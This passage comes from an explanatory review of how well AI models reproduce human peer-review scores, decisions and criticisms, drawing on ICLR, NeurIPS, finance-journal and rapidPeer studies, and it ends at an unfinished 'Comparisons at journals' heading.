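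If two referees correlate at 0.4, no reviewer can be expected to correlate at 1 with either of them. Consider an ideal reviewer who knows the consensus, meaning the average score that a very large number of referees would give each paper. Treat each real referee's score as the sum of two parts:

score = consensus + personal deviation

Two referees' scores have only the consensus in common. If the scores have a variance (a measure of their spread) of 1 and correlate at 0.4, the consensus therefore supplies 0.4 of the variance. The other 0.6 comes from personal opinion, which the ideal reviewer can't predict. The correlation between the consensus and one referee's score is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, or 0.4/(√0.4 × 1) = √0.4, which is about 0.63.

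An AI reviewer that correlates at 0.5 with single referees therefore reaches about 80% of the maximum possible correlation. If it correlates at 0.4, the same as the referees with each other, it follows the consensus about as well as one referee does. The maximum is higher when the target is an average of several referees, because their deviations partly cancel out. For k referees who correlate at r, it is √[kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)], which is 0.85 for four referees who correlate at 0.4.

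Huang and Zhou applied this reasoning to 8,655 papers from ICLR 2025. The ICC was 0.33 for a single referee and 0.66 for the average of a paper's referees, who typically numbered about four. The ceiling on correlation with the average score is therefore 0.81. In their sample with evenly spread scores the ceiling was 0.95, so correlations from the two sets of papers aren't comparable.

The calculation assumes that referees' deviations are unrelated to each other and to the consensus, and equally large for all referees. If all referees overrate fluent writing, that shared error becomes part of the consensus, and a reviewer can reach the ceiling by copying it. The ceiling then measures how well a system can predict referees' opinions, not how well it can judge science. The assumption that deviations are unrelated also fails when referees read each other's reviews before settling their scores.

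The 2014 experiment suggests that referees on the same committee do not score papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that splits each score into the paper's quality, the referee's usual harshness, and an opinion peculiar to that referee. After they removed the harshness, quality and opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. The average scores of two committees of three referees should then correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was only 0.55. One likely explanation is that referees on the same committee moved closer together during discussion. The model would treat this as agreement about quality, even though the other committee did not share it.

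### Pairs of referees

The standard source for journals is *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and an average κ of 0.17. Agreement was no better in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, and hiding the authors' names made no measurable difference. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies with low agreement often went unpublished, so the true average ICC may be lower than 0.34.

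A newer pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, *Structured peer review*, had referees answer the same specific questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed at least partly 72% of the time on whether a manuscript flowed well, but only 52% on the statistics and 53% on whether the data supported the conclusions. Referees thus agreed least on the questions closest to correctness, which ought to have definite answers but also take the most work to answer. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

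Estimates from conferences vary widely:

| Source | Scores | Measure | Agreement between referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhou | ICLR 2025, final | ICC | 0.33 |
| Jiang and Ng | ICLR 2025, sample of about 300 papers | Spearman | 0.41 |
| Baumann and colleagues | ICLR 2026, before rebuttal | Pearson | 0.18 |
| *Paper Quality Assessment* | CCN 2023, abstracts only | Pearson | 0.16 |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021, two committees | Pearson, converted to one referee | about 0.25 |

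The figure of 0.41 comes from Jiang and Ng's *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, which describes a public reviewing website. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, calculated their figure from 112,180 pairs of referees. Most of these are probably the pairs that *DeepInstructor* counted, so the same scores can have a closeness of around 0.8 and a correlation of 0.18. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) studied CCN, a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience where all the referees were also authors. Adjusting for differences in how referees used the scale raised the correlation there to at most 0.19.

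The last row applies the formula for averages in reverse to estimate the correlation between single referees. In 2021, the committees' initial average scores correlated at 0.575. A committee usually had four referees, so single referees from different committees would correlate at about 0.25. Discussion between the two committees could not have inflated this figure.

Discussion probably explains some of the gap between the low and high estimates, since the 2025 scores are final and the 2026 scores are not. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because disagreement at ICLR fell by only about a tenth after rebuttal, according to a measurement cited in *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by a different Huang. The two years also had different scoring scales and referees. *The Review Lottery* simulates pairs of committees from nine years of ICLR scores and finds no robust upward trend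 in disagreement, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The simulation is biased because it treats agreement reached in discussion as agreement about the paper. It gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the 2021 experiment.

*Paper Quality Assessment* found that more confident referees agreed more with each other in ICLR 2023 data. The correlation rose from 0.24 among referees who rated their confidence at 2 to 0.49 among those who rated it at 5, but only 10% of referees chose 5. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway and found mostly small effects of referees' expertise, experience and similarity to each other on disagreement.

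An AI reviewer normally writes its review without seeing the others, so the fairest baseline is the agreement between referees before they discuss the paper. On these figures, that is a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. A study that compares a model with referees' final scores uses a higher baseline, partly because the referees set those scores after a discussion that did not include the model.

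### Three traps

**The paper may be in the model's training data.** ICLR publishes its papers, reviews and decisions, and a model trained on them could be reproducing a verdict instead of assessing the paper. Researchers usually guard against this by testing models on papers newer than their training data. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used ICLR 2026 papers and models whose training data ended before the submission period, and turned off web search. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) required only that the training data end before 2026, so that it couldn't include the decisions. This is a weaker safeguard, because authors submitted the papers in September 2025 and they could have been in training data by December. Even the stricter rule can't exclude papers that authors posted online before submitting them.

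The PDF may also differ from the one the referees read. For accepted ICLR 2026 papers, the public PDF is the final "camera-ready" version, which authors revise in response to the reviews, while for rejected papers it is the version the referees saw (Alharbi, 2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*). Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the original versions of accepted papers and recovered only 16.

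This makes some measures look too high and others too low. Only the accepted papers have benefited from expert advice, so the AI reviewer's scores will separate them from the rejected ones more easily than they should. Overlap of criticisms will look too low. If our student adds the two datasets that her referees requested, an AI reviewer that reads the final version has no reason to ask for them. The final version may also have a header showing where it was published. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed such marks from their PDFs, but that doesn't undo the revisions.

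Decisions depend on the human scores. Huang found that a paper's average score and the spread of its scores, together with the year, predicted ICLR decisions with an AUROC of 0.93. Area chairs read those scores before deciding, so this result doesn't show that referees are accurate. Jiang and Ng found an AUROC of 0.84 for a single referee's score and 0.75 for their system's. They warn that the comparison favours the referee, whose score helped determine the outcome.

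The same problem can affect a human baseline if each referee is compared with an average that includes their own score. Three referees who score papers at random will each still correlate at about 0.58 with the average of all three. That is why the example with scores of 3, 5 and 8 compared each referee with the other two. The equivalent for decisions is to compare a referee's score with the verdict of a committee that never saw it. The duplicated NeurIPS papers from 2021 allow this comparison, and both sets of reviews are public for the accepted papers. But those papers have been online for years, so they may well be in a current model's training data.

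## How closely do AI scores match human scores and decisions?

Language models judged papers poorly at first. In 2023 Liu and Shah asked a model to pick the better abstract in each pair, and it chose wrong more than half the time, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026). A year later the company Sakana AI presented a system that writes machine-learning papers and scores them. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the system's first automated reviewer, which ran on GPT-4o, predicted the decisions on 500 ICLR 2022 submissions with 70% accuracy, compared with 73% for human committees.

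The latest version, the simulated committee in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, runs on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, and combines five reviews into one decision. Its balanced accuracy on past ICLR papers is 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of its rejected papers that the reviewer also rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything gets 50%, however selective the conference is.

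The human figures come from the duplicated NeurIPS papers of 2021. They exclude withdrawn papers and treat one committee's decisions as correct and the other's as predictions. On this basis, the counts in the previous section give an accuracy of 73%, a balanced accuracy of 66% and an F1 score of 0.49. F1 is twice the number of papers that both sides accept, divided by the two sides' total acceptances.

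Sakana AI emphasizes that its reviewer's F1 score of 0.62 exceeds the committees' 0.49. This comparison is weak because F1 rises with the share of accepted papers in the sample. A reviewer that accepted everything would score 0.41 at a conference that accepts 26% of papers, and 0.67 on a sample in which half the papers were accepted. Balanced accuracy doesn't rise with that share, so the reviewer's 69% against the committees' 66% is the better comparison, though *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* acknowledges that it is inexact because the papers came from different conferences.

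ICLR's old decisions are public, so the model could have memorized some of them. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that the automated reviewer predicted decisions with 69% accuracy for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for 2025 papers, which could not have been in the training data. Memorization therefore seems to explain little of its accuracy. On the 2025 papers, it predicted ICLR's decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee, with several referees and an area chair, predicted another's.

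### Three frontier models on 300 papers

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez asked whether newer models can also pick out the best of the accepted papers. At ICLR 2026, most accepted papers became posters, and 224 of 13,718 submissions earned an oral presentation. The researchers took 100 oral papers, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers on similar topics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with ICLR's advice to referees in the prompt. The models had to choose a rating from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it. The 900 reviews cost about $300.

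| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referees (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none separated oral papers from posters, whereas the referees' average ratings clearly did. Gemini's ratings were high throughout. Its typical rating for a rejected paper was a 6, which is a recommendation to accept, and it gave 16 rejected papers an 8. GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings did not differ significantly from the referees' on rejected papers and posters, but they were lower on oral papers. No model gave a 0 or a 10, while the referees gave both.

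The models' failure on oral papers is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Each paper's referee score is an average of several scores, so it can take values such as 5.33, while each model scored a paper once on a scale with six values. Area chairs could also see the referees' scores when they chose papers for talks. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed that human committees can't reproduce these choices either.

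The models may look slightly better at separating accepted from rejected papers than they are, because the public PDFs of accepted papers are usually the revised versions. The reported p-values also have a problem. With 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, the test statistic, Mann-Whitney U, should be about 10,000 if the scores don't differ, and further from 10,000 if they do. Gemini's value is the furthest from 10,000 but has the weakest p-value, so the medians are easier to trust than the exact p-values.

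### How high, and how well correlated

Language models scored papers much more generously than human referees in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper by Baumann and colleagues against AI-written reviews. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, telling each model that it was the best reviewer in the world and that only "the best of the best papers get accepted". GPT-5.1 nevertheless gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the referees. On ICLR's scale, the referees' average corresponds to a rejection and GPT-5.1's to a fairly comfortable acceptance.

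This is score inflation, which Idahl and Ahmadi saw in the models of 2024. It is a separate problem from ranking papers badly. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with those of individual referees, which Baumann and colleagues call weak. But this is about the same as the correlation between two referees of the same paper, which was 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference.

The 0.15 correlation also combines two rather different reviewers, GPT-5.1 and Claude. GPT-5.1 correlated with single referees at 0.26 and Claude at 0.12, which is too low to distinguish from zero with only 60 papers. Pooling their scores lowers the joint correlation because the 1.2-point gap between the models' averages is unrelated to the papers. GPT-5.1 gave higher scores on average, which a conference could correct for by raising its acceptance threshold. With so few papers, GPT-5.1's apparent lead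 over the human baseline could easily be luck.

### Why referees' scores predict decisions so well

The same paper compares how well AI and human scores predict ICLR's decisions, using different data from the 60-paper experiment, and finds that human scores are clearly better. Of the 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a commercial detector classified 15,899 as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues took the 8,015 papers with at least one such review and at least one other, averaged the scores of the two groups separately, and calculated how well each average separated accepted from rejected papers. The AUROC was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores. Some of the "AI" scores may be human, since a referee can choose the score and have a chatbot write only the text.

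However, the area chairs had read the human scores, which gives those scores the advantage described in the previous section. If the referees had scored papers at random and the area chairs had accepted those with the highest averages, the referees' scores would have predicted the decisions almost perfectly, while an outside reviewer who understood every paper would have done no better than chance.

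The area chairs also saw the AI-written reviews, so the AI scores shared this advantage, but to a smaller degree. An ICLR paper had about four reviews, so a paper with one AI-written review typically had three human ones, which gave the human average less random variation and more votes. Area chairs may also have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUROC gap between human and AI scores shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047, with 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores. All the reviews together reach 0.884 on the larger set, as expected, since these are the scores the area chairs saw.

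A fairer comparison would use scores that had no influence on the decision, such as those from the second NeurIPS committee or from any AI reviewer run after the decision. For a reviewer that gives only an accept or reject verdict, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the results fit in one table.

| Source of the score or verdict | Decisions it predicts | Did it influence them? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
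| o4-mini reviewer, verdict only | ICLR 2017–2024 | No | 0.69 |
| o4-mini reviewer, verdict only | ICLR 2025 | No | 0.66 |
| One human committee, verdict only | The other committee, NeurIPS 2021 | No | 0.66 |
| Jiang and Ng's system | ICLR | No | 0.75 |
| One referee, in Jiang and Ng's test | ICLR | Yes | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ICLR 2026, 504 papers | No | 0.71 |
| AI-written reviews from referees | ICLR 2026, 8,015 papers | Yes | 0.71 |
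| Other reviews of the same papers | ICLR 2026, 8,015 papers | Yes | 0.82 |

Every score that played no part in the decision, including the human committee's, falls between 0.66 and 0.75. The committee's figure would probably rise if it were based on average scores instead of verdicts, since a verdict doesn't distinguish a clear accept from a marginal one. The AI-written reviews that referees submitted had some influence on the decisions, yet they predicted them no better than an outside model did.

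### One model closer to the panel than a referee

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who studied 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. For each paper, they also measured how close the model's score and one referee's score each were to the average of the other referees' scores.

Claude's closeness to the panel's average was 0.882, and the referees' was 0.835. Claude was a little over one point from the average, and a referee was about one and a half points away. The design is sound in one respect, since the model and the referee are compared with the same average and neither contributed to it. Only Claude was closer than the referees, as GPT-5.5 had a closeness of 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

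This result shows that, on these papers, Claude's score is a better guess at a panel's average score than one more referee's score is. It doesn't show that Claude is better at telling good papers from bad ones, because a scorer that gives every paper the same middling number also gets a high closeness, as the previous section explained. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample, the referees' median was 4 for rejected papers and 5.33 for posters. A scorer that gave everything 4.7, close to Claude's average of 4.68, would be about 0.7 points from the typical paper of either kind and might well match Claude's closeness. Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report closeness for such a scorer.

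Researchers in one study fitted a curve that converts each model's scores into probabilities of acceptance, then tested it on papers not used in the fitting. They calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), so lower is better. Half the papers were accepted, so the constant baseline, a forecast of 50% for every paper, scores 0.250. Claude scored 0.215, Gemini 0.238 and GPT-5.5 0.243.

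Claude's scores therefore reduce the error of a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual papers by about 14%, and GPT-5.5's reduce it by about 3%. The curve also cancels out a model's generosity or severity, which counts against the model when measuring closeness to the panel, so Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 on error reduction although its scores were further from the panel's.

### Claims from the developers of reviewing systems

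According to Lu and colleagues, Jiang and Ng's system, Stanford's Agentic Reviewer, agrees with a human referee about as well as two human referees agree with each other (a correlation of 0.41). Its developers calibrated it on ICLR 2025 reviews, so its scores reflect how that conference's referees use their scale and what they tend to reward. Agreement might be lower at a venue with other habits. The claim is still plausible, because the models in Baumann and colleagues' experiment reached the human baseline without such calibration, although that baseline was much lower.

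*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in repeated rounds of AI review, so a bad reviewer would lead it to keep improving the wrong things. Its developers compared the reviewer's scores with those of ICLR referees on 650 papers, and they say it beats other automated reviewers on nearly every measure. Only 50 of the papers are from ICLR 2026. The other 600 come from earlier conferences with public reviews, so the verdicts may be in recent models' training data. Beating other automated reviewers is also weak evidence of how the system would compare with a human referee.

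### Finance and accounting

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine learning, where conferences publish their reviews. Finance and accounting journals keep referee reports confidential, so Lu and colleagues relied on the one public part of the process, whether a paper is published. They collected the versions of papers presented at the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, then checked two years later which had appeared in the three leading finance journals. Of the 276 papers in the main analysis, 18 had.

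The reviewer was a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended three months before the first meeting. The prompt was three sentences long, as a busy referee might write it. It asked for a report, a recommendation, an overall score out of 100, and scores out of 10 for four qualities:

- Originality, meaning a new idea, dataset or design
- Significance, meaning the importance of the question and the size of the contribution if the results are correct
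- Correctness, meaning whether the analysis and its interpretation are convincing
- Exposition, meaning clarity and organisation

The researchers averaged the model's scores from four runs for each paper and adjusted for the paper's length, the number of authors, and the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts. Overall scores clustered around 82, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, but a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to appear in a leading journal, a 44% increase on the base rate of 6.5%. The model's memory of the papers is unlikely to explain this. When asked about each paper's publication outcome, it answered "don't know" for 90% of them, and adjusting for its guesses barely changed the result.

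GPT-4o's scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Correctness and exposition each predicted publication better than the overall score, which combines all four. This differs from how finance researchers describe their own decisions. In a well-known guide for referees, Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer write that most submissions are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full text of this guide and asked it to score the papers again. Its originality and significance scores still did not predict publication, and its exposition and overall scores no longer did.

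The model's opinion of a paper's importance was worthless here. Lu and colleagues argue that this is because novelty and importance depend on a changing literature and on what people in the field value, whereas a reader can check correctness and clarity against the paper itself. Telling a model that importance matters doesn't give it knowledge of either the literature or the field's values. GPT-5, which was trained on more of the literature, did no better at judging novelty and importance.

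Other explanations are possible. The programme committees had already selected these papers, probably partly for their interest, so the papers may have differed little in importance. The two-year limit may also matter, because a tidy, thoroughly checked draft is closer to publication than a rough draft of a bolder paper. The correctness and exposition scores may therefore partly measure how finished a paper was.

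The evidence for a sharp split between the two pairs of qualities is also thinner than the conclusions suggest, because it rests on 18 publications. With GPT-5, the regression coefficient was 0.68 for correctness and 0.39 for significance. Only the correctness coefficient passes the usual test of statistical significance, but the two differ by no more than about one standard error, so the data can't establish that correctness is the better predictor. The researchers repeated the exercise on 41 accounting papers, five of which were published in a leading accounting journal. Correctness again predicted publication and originality fell just short of doing so, but five papers can't settle much. The study links correctness scores to editors' decisions, but nobody examined whether papers with high scores had fewer errors.

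Lu and colleagues cite an economics study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) in which models' ratings of published papers tracked the prestige of the journals they appeared in. Some models also rated a paper higher when it carried a prominent author's name. Lu and colleagues' model could see authors' names too, but no measure of author standing predicted publication in their sample, so the names are unlikely to explain the model's success.

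### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model matters most for the level of the scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave six models the same prompt and the same 504 papers, and the average scores ranged from 3.55 for GPT-5.5 to 8.02 for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. The other two open-weight models, GLM 4.7 and Gemma 3, averaged 6.28 and 7.12. Inflation is therefore far from universal among current models, and GPT-5.5 scored severely. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used different prompts and papers, so the gap may not mean that OpenAI's models have become stricter.

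Prompts have a smaller effect. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues progressively shortened theirs by removing the review criteria, the score descriptions and the separate ratings for each quality, Claude's average score rose from 4.3 to 4.7 on a subset of lightly rewritten papers. Their prompt defines a 5 as borderline or a weak accept, but ICLR's referees couldn't give a 5 and had to choose between 4 and 6, so averages from the two scales aren't quite comparable.

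The number of runs also differs between studies. When the researchers had each model review the same ten papers ten times, the standard deviation of the scores for a single paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude, but 1.24 for Gemini. A single Gemini score is therefore a noisy estimate of the average score Gemini would give that paper. Sakana AI's system combines five reviews, and Lu and colleagues averaged four, which probably makes those reviewers look better than a single run would.

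The samples also affect how hard it is to predict decisions. Oral papers make up a third of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample but under 2% of ICLR's submissions, and having many very good papers in a sample makes it easier to tell accepted from rejected. Baumann and colleagues drew their 60 papers at random, with many more cases near the borderline. The finance papers had all passed a selection already, which makes prediction harder still.

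The correlation also depends on whether the AI's scores are compared with those of a single referee or the average of several. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.26 with those of single referees. By the reasoning in the previous section, the same scores would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of four referees. Two studies could therefore report different correlations for the same AI reviewer.

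A conference that used AI scores would have to settle all of this before setting a cutoff, and again whenever the model changed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat 4.5 as the acceptance threshold. At that cutoff, Qwen3 VL would accept nearly every paper, while GPT-5.5, given the same papers and instructions, would reject most of them.

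## Do AI reviewers raise the same points as human referees, and are their reviews better?

A model can match referees' scores but make different criticisms. Those criticisms matter because authors use them to revise their papers and area chairs use them to understand the scores. Researchers evaluate the text of AI reviews by counting the criticisms a model shares with referees or by asking judges which of two reviews is better.

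### Matching one criticism with another

*Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) established the method of counting shared criticisms. The researchers had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, review 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, all of which already had human reviews. A language model then matched criticisms across each paper's reviews and rated how close each match was. The researchers kept only the close matches and calculated what share of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review.

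The measured overlap depends on how strict the matcher is. Suppose one of our student's referees asks for a medical dataset, finds a proof hard to follow and doubts that the method is new. An AI reviewer asks for more varied datasets, confidence intervals and a comparison with a rival method. A strict matcher would find no overlap, but a lenient one would pair the two requests for data and count a third of the AI reviewer's criticisms as matches. An overlap of 30% is therefore hard to interpret unless the same matcher has also been used to compare two human referees.

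GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human referee's about as much as a second referee's did. The overlap was 30.9% on the journal papers, compared with 28.6% between two referees, and 39.2% on the ICLR papers, compared with 35.3%. To test whether generic comments explained this overlap, the researchers also compared GPT-4's feedback with reviews of different papers. The overlap fell below 1% for the journals and to about 4% for ICLR, so most of the shared points were specific to the paper.

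Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers in AI and computational biology to try the system on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more useful than comments from at least some human referees. The second figure reflects a low standard of comparison, since most researchers have received at least one useless review.

Models newer than GPT-4 overlap with referees to about the same extent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) covers 82 Nature-family papers. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a referee's review, and another referee raised 25.8% of them. The two studies divide by different totals and match criticisms differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both the AI reviewer was only one or two percentage points above the human baseline on journal papers. Overlap may have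 little room to grow, because some of a referee's criticisms would occur to any competent reader and the rest reflect that referee's own interests, which a better reviewer couldn't predict.

### What models complain about

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that the three models in their ICLR comparison and the human referees all frequently raised concerns about the experiments, the theory, the clarity of the writing and the novelty of the method. The models complained more often than the referees about insufficient comparison with baselines, while the referees complained more often that a paper did not analyse its computing costs.

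The models usually read the revised versions of accepted papers, which may explain part of this if authors had already added the figures on computing requirements that referees wanted. But authors often add baselines during revision too, which should have reduced the models' requests for them. The models' tendency to ask for baselines is therefore probably real, and may be even stronger than the comparison suggests. The criticism is easy to make because almost any paper could include one more rival method, and the prompt told the models to list strong and weak points as comprehensively as possible. Referees may care more about computing requirements because they have to run such methods on their own hardware.

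Novelty was a clearer gap in earlier models. In Liang and colleagues' ICLR data, GPT-4 commented on it roughly a tenth as often as referees did. Shin and colleagues (2025) later found that off-the-shelf models mostly criticized technical validity and largely neglected novelty. This fits Lu and colleagues' result that GPT-4o's originality scores did not predict publication in finance journals. A reviewer that rarely questions novelty will let through competent papers that add very little, the kind the ICML chairs complain about. The 2026 models often raise novelty, but counting their complaints can't show whether those complaints are justified.

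### Having scientists check each criticism

Overlap gives no credit for a good point that every referee missed, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also reports how 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews. The scientists, who work in the physical, biological and health sciences, spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether it came with enough evidence.

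The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human referee, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the ratings overall, and the top-rated referee scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were not similar to any in the human reviews.

This is better evidence than overlap because people with relevant expertise judged each point on its merits. A GPT-5.2 review has stronger points on average, but an editor would still need someone to weed out the wrong ones.

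The study also found that AI reviewers overlap with each other much more than human referees do (21.0% compared with 3.1%). The 3.1% must come from a stricter measure than the 25.8% above, since both figures describe pairs of human referees. On either measure, a second human referee adds many points that the first missed, and a second AI reviewer appears to add fewer.

### 134 paid reviews against Claude

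*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the boldest claim for AI reviews. Both researchers work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which King directs. The institute developed rapidPeer, a service that reviews university faculty's drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Specialists in the field choose reviewers from other institutions, and the service pays these reviewers well. It asks them to read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and suggest improvements throughout, without dwelling on whether the draft is good enough for a particular journal.

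The human reviews are an unusually strong benchmark. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week after receiving their review, 88% rated its quality as high or very high. Former journal editors whom King and Worthington consulted informally said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). The papers included statistical studies, mathematical models and purely qualitative work. They believe that people wrote all the reviews, since many predate ChatGPT and neither the quality nor the style of the reviews changed over time.

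Claude Opus 4.8, set to its maximum reasoning effort, then reviewed each paper twice. In the "matched" condition, it received the anonymous manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, with no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a custom prompt and web access, and ran an average of 12.4 searches per review. King and Worthington wrote the custom prompt before any judging and did not include the judging criteria in it.

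The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. It first decided which of seven areas applied to each paper: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. This way, reviews of a paper with no figures would not be judged on how they discussed figures. GPT-5.5 then ranked the human and AI reviews overall and within each relevant area, and gave each review scores from 0 to 10. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model.

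GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in all 134 pairs. The editors preferred it in 26 of their 30 judgements (87%), and according to Times Higher Education the AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas. King and Worthington had expected AI to win in some areas, some of the time. King told the magazine that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does. Any interest they had in the outcome therefore favoured human reviewers.

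### Was the judge biased?

A language model may not judge fairly between a human's review and another model's. King and Worthington cite research showing that models can prefer text written by other models, and that overall quality scores can be too high for reviews that are fluent but generic. They ran several checks, summarised in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) and *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

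| Possible bias | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours whichever review it reads first | Run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same | AI review won all 134 pairs |
| The judge likes the way models write | Rewrite the human reviews in the AI's style | AI reviews kept their advantage |
| The judge rewards length | Compare only reviews of similar length | AI reviews kept their advantage |
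| The judge can't see the paper | Give it the full manuscript | AI review won at least 132 of 134 pairs, and the human review won none |
| Fluent criticisms may be false | Compare each review's claims with the manuscript | AI reviews had about a third of the human rate of incorrect claims, and no invented sources |

Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges did not have the papers, so the test measured whether they liked the form of a review. He adds that no placebo test separated form from substance. The manuscript check answers the first point for GPT-5.5, though not for the editors. The rewriting check is close to the placebo test he wants. It changes the wording but not the content, so a preference for the way models write can't explain the whole result.

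GPT-5.5 chose the human review in none of the 134 pairs, which is still odd. If it had chosen the human review as often as the editors did, in about 13% of cases, it would have done so in around 18 pairs. The editors may have been inconsistent, or GPT-5.5 may have responded to something that nearly every AI review had and the human ones lacked, such as a comment on every topic in the rubric. Rewriting the human reviews would not remove that advantage, because the rewritten reviews would still cover the same topics.

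The editors' judgements therefore matter a great deal, but there are only 30 of them, from three people reading the same ten pairs. Treating the 30 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95% for the editors' preference. If the sample is effectively ten, the lower end drops to around 55%. The editors probably do prefer the AI reviews, but ten pairs are too few to tell by how much.

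The lower rate of incorrect claims is the most surprising result, because the scientists in the Nature-family study found that AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated referee. Claude Opus 4.8 may be more accurate than the models in that study. The two studies also measured different things. If a reviewer writes that a paper reports no confidence intervals, that claim can be checked against the manuscript. The scientists in the Nature-family study also had to consider whether the paper needed them when they judged whether a criticism was correct. A model could easily describe a manuscript accurately but be worse at judging which omissions matter.

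A review with a lower error rate can also contain just as many errors if it makes more claims. If an AI review makes three times as many claims as a human one, with a third of the error rate, the author has the same number of false statements to deal with.

### What the contest leaves open

The rapidPeer reviews were meant to help authors, and reviewers were instructed not to focus on a paper's suitability for a journal. The results therefore don't show that Claude would give an editor better advice about what to publish. Musgrave argues that a good referee picks out the few points that matter and deals with them properly, rather than listing every small fault. Such a review might score badly on a rubric with seven areas. The rubric is a fair test of reviews for rapidPeer, which asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, but a less fair test of reviews for journals.

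King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after their authors followed the reviews. A long list of accurate comments can lead an author to fix many small problems without strengthening the main argument. A direct test would give some authors AI reviews and others human reviews, then have experts compare the revised papers with the originals.

All the papers went through one service, and one model did nearly all the judging. Some of the older papers have probably been published since their authors sent them to rapidPeer, so Claude may have seen the finished versions during training. King and Worthington also tested for this, and write that AI wins "no matter how we look at the data". Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

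### Comparisons at journals

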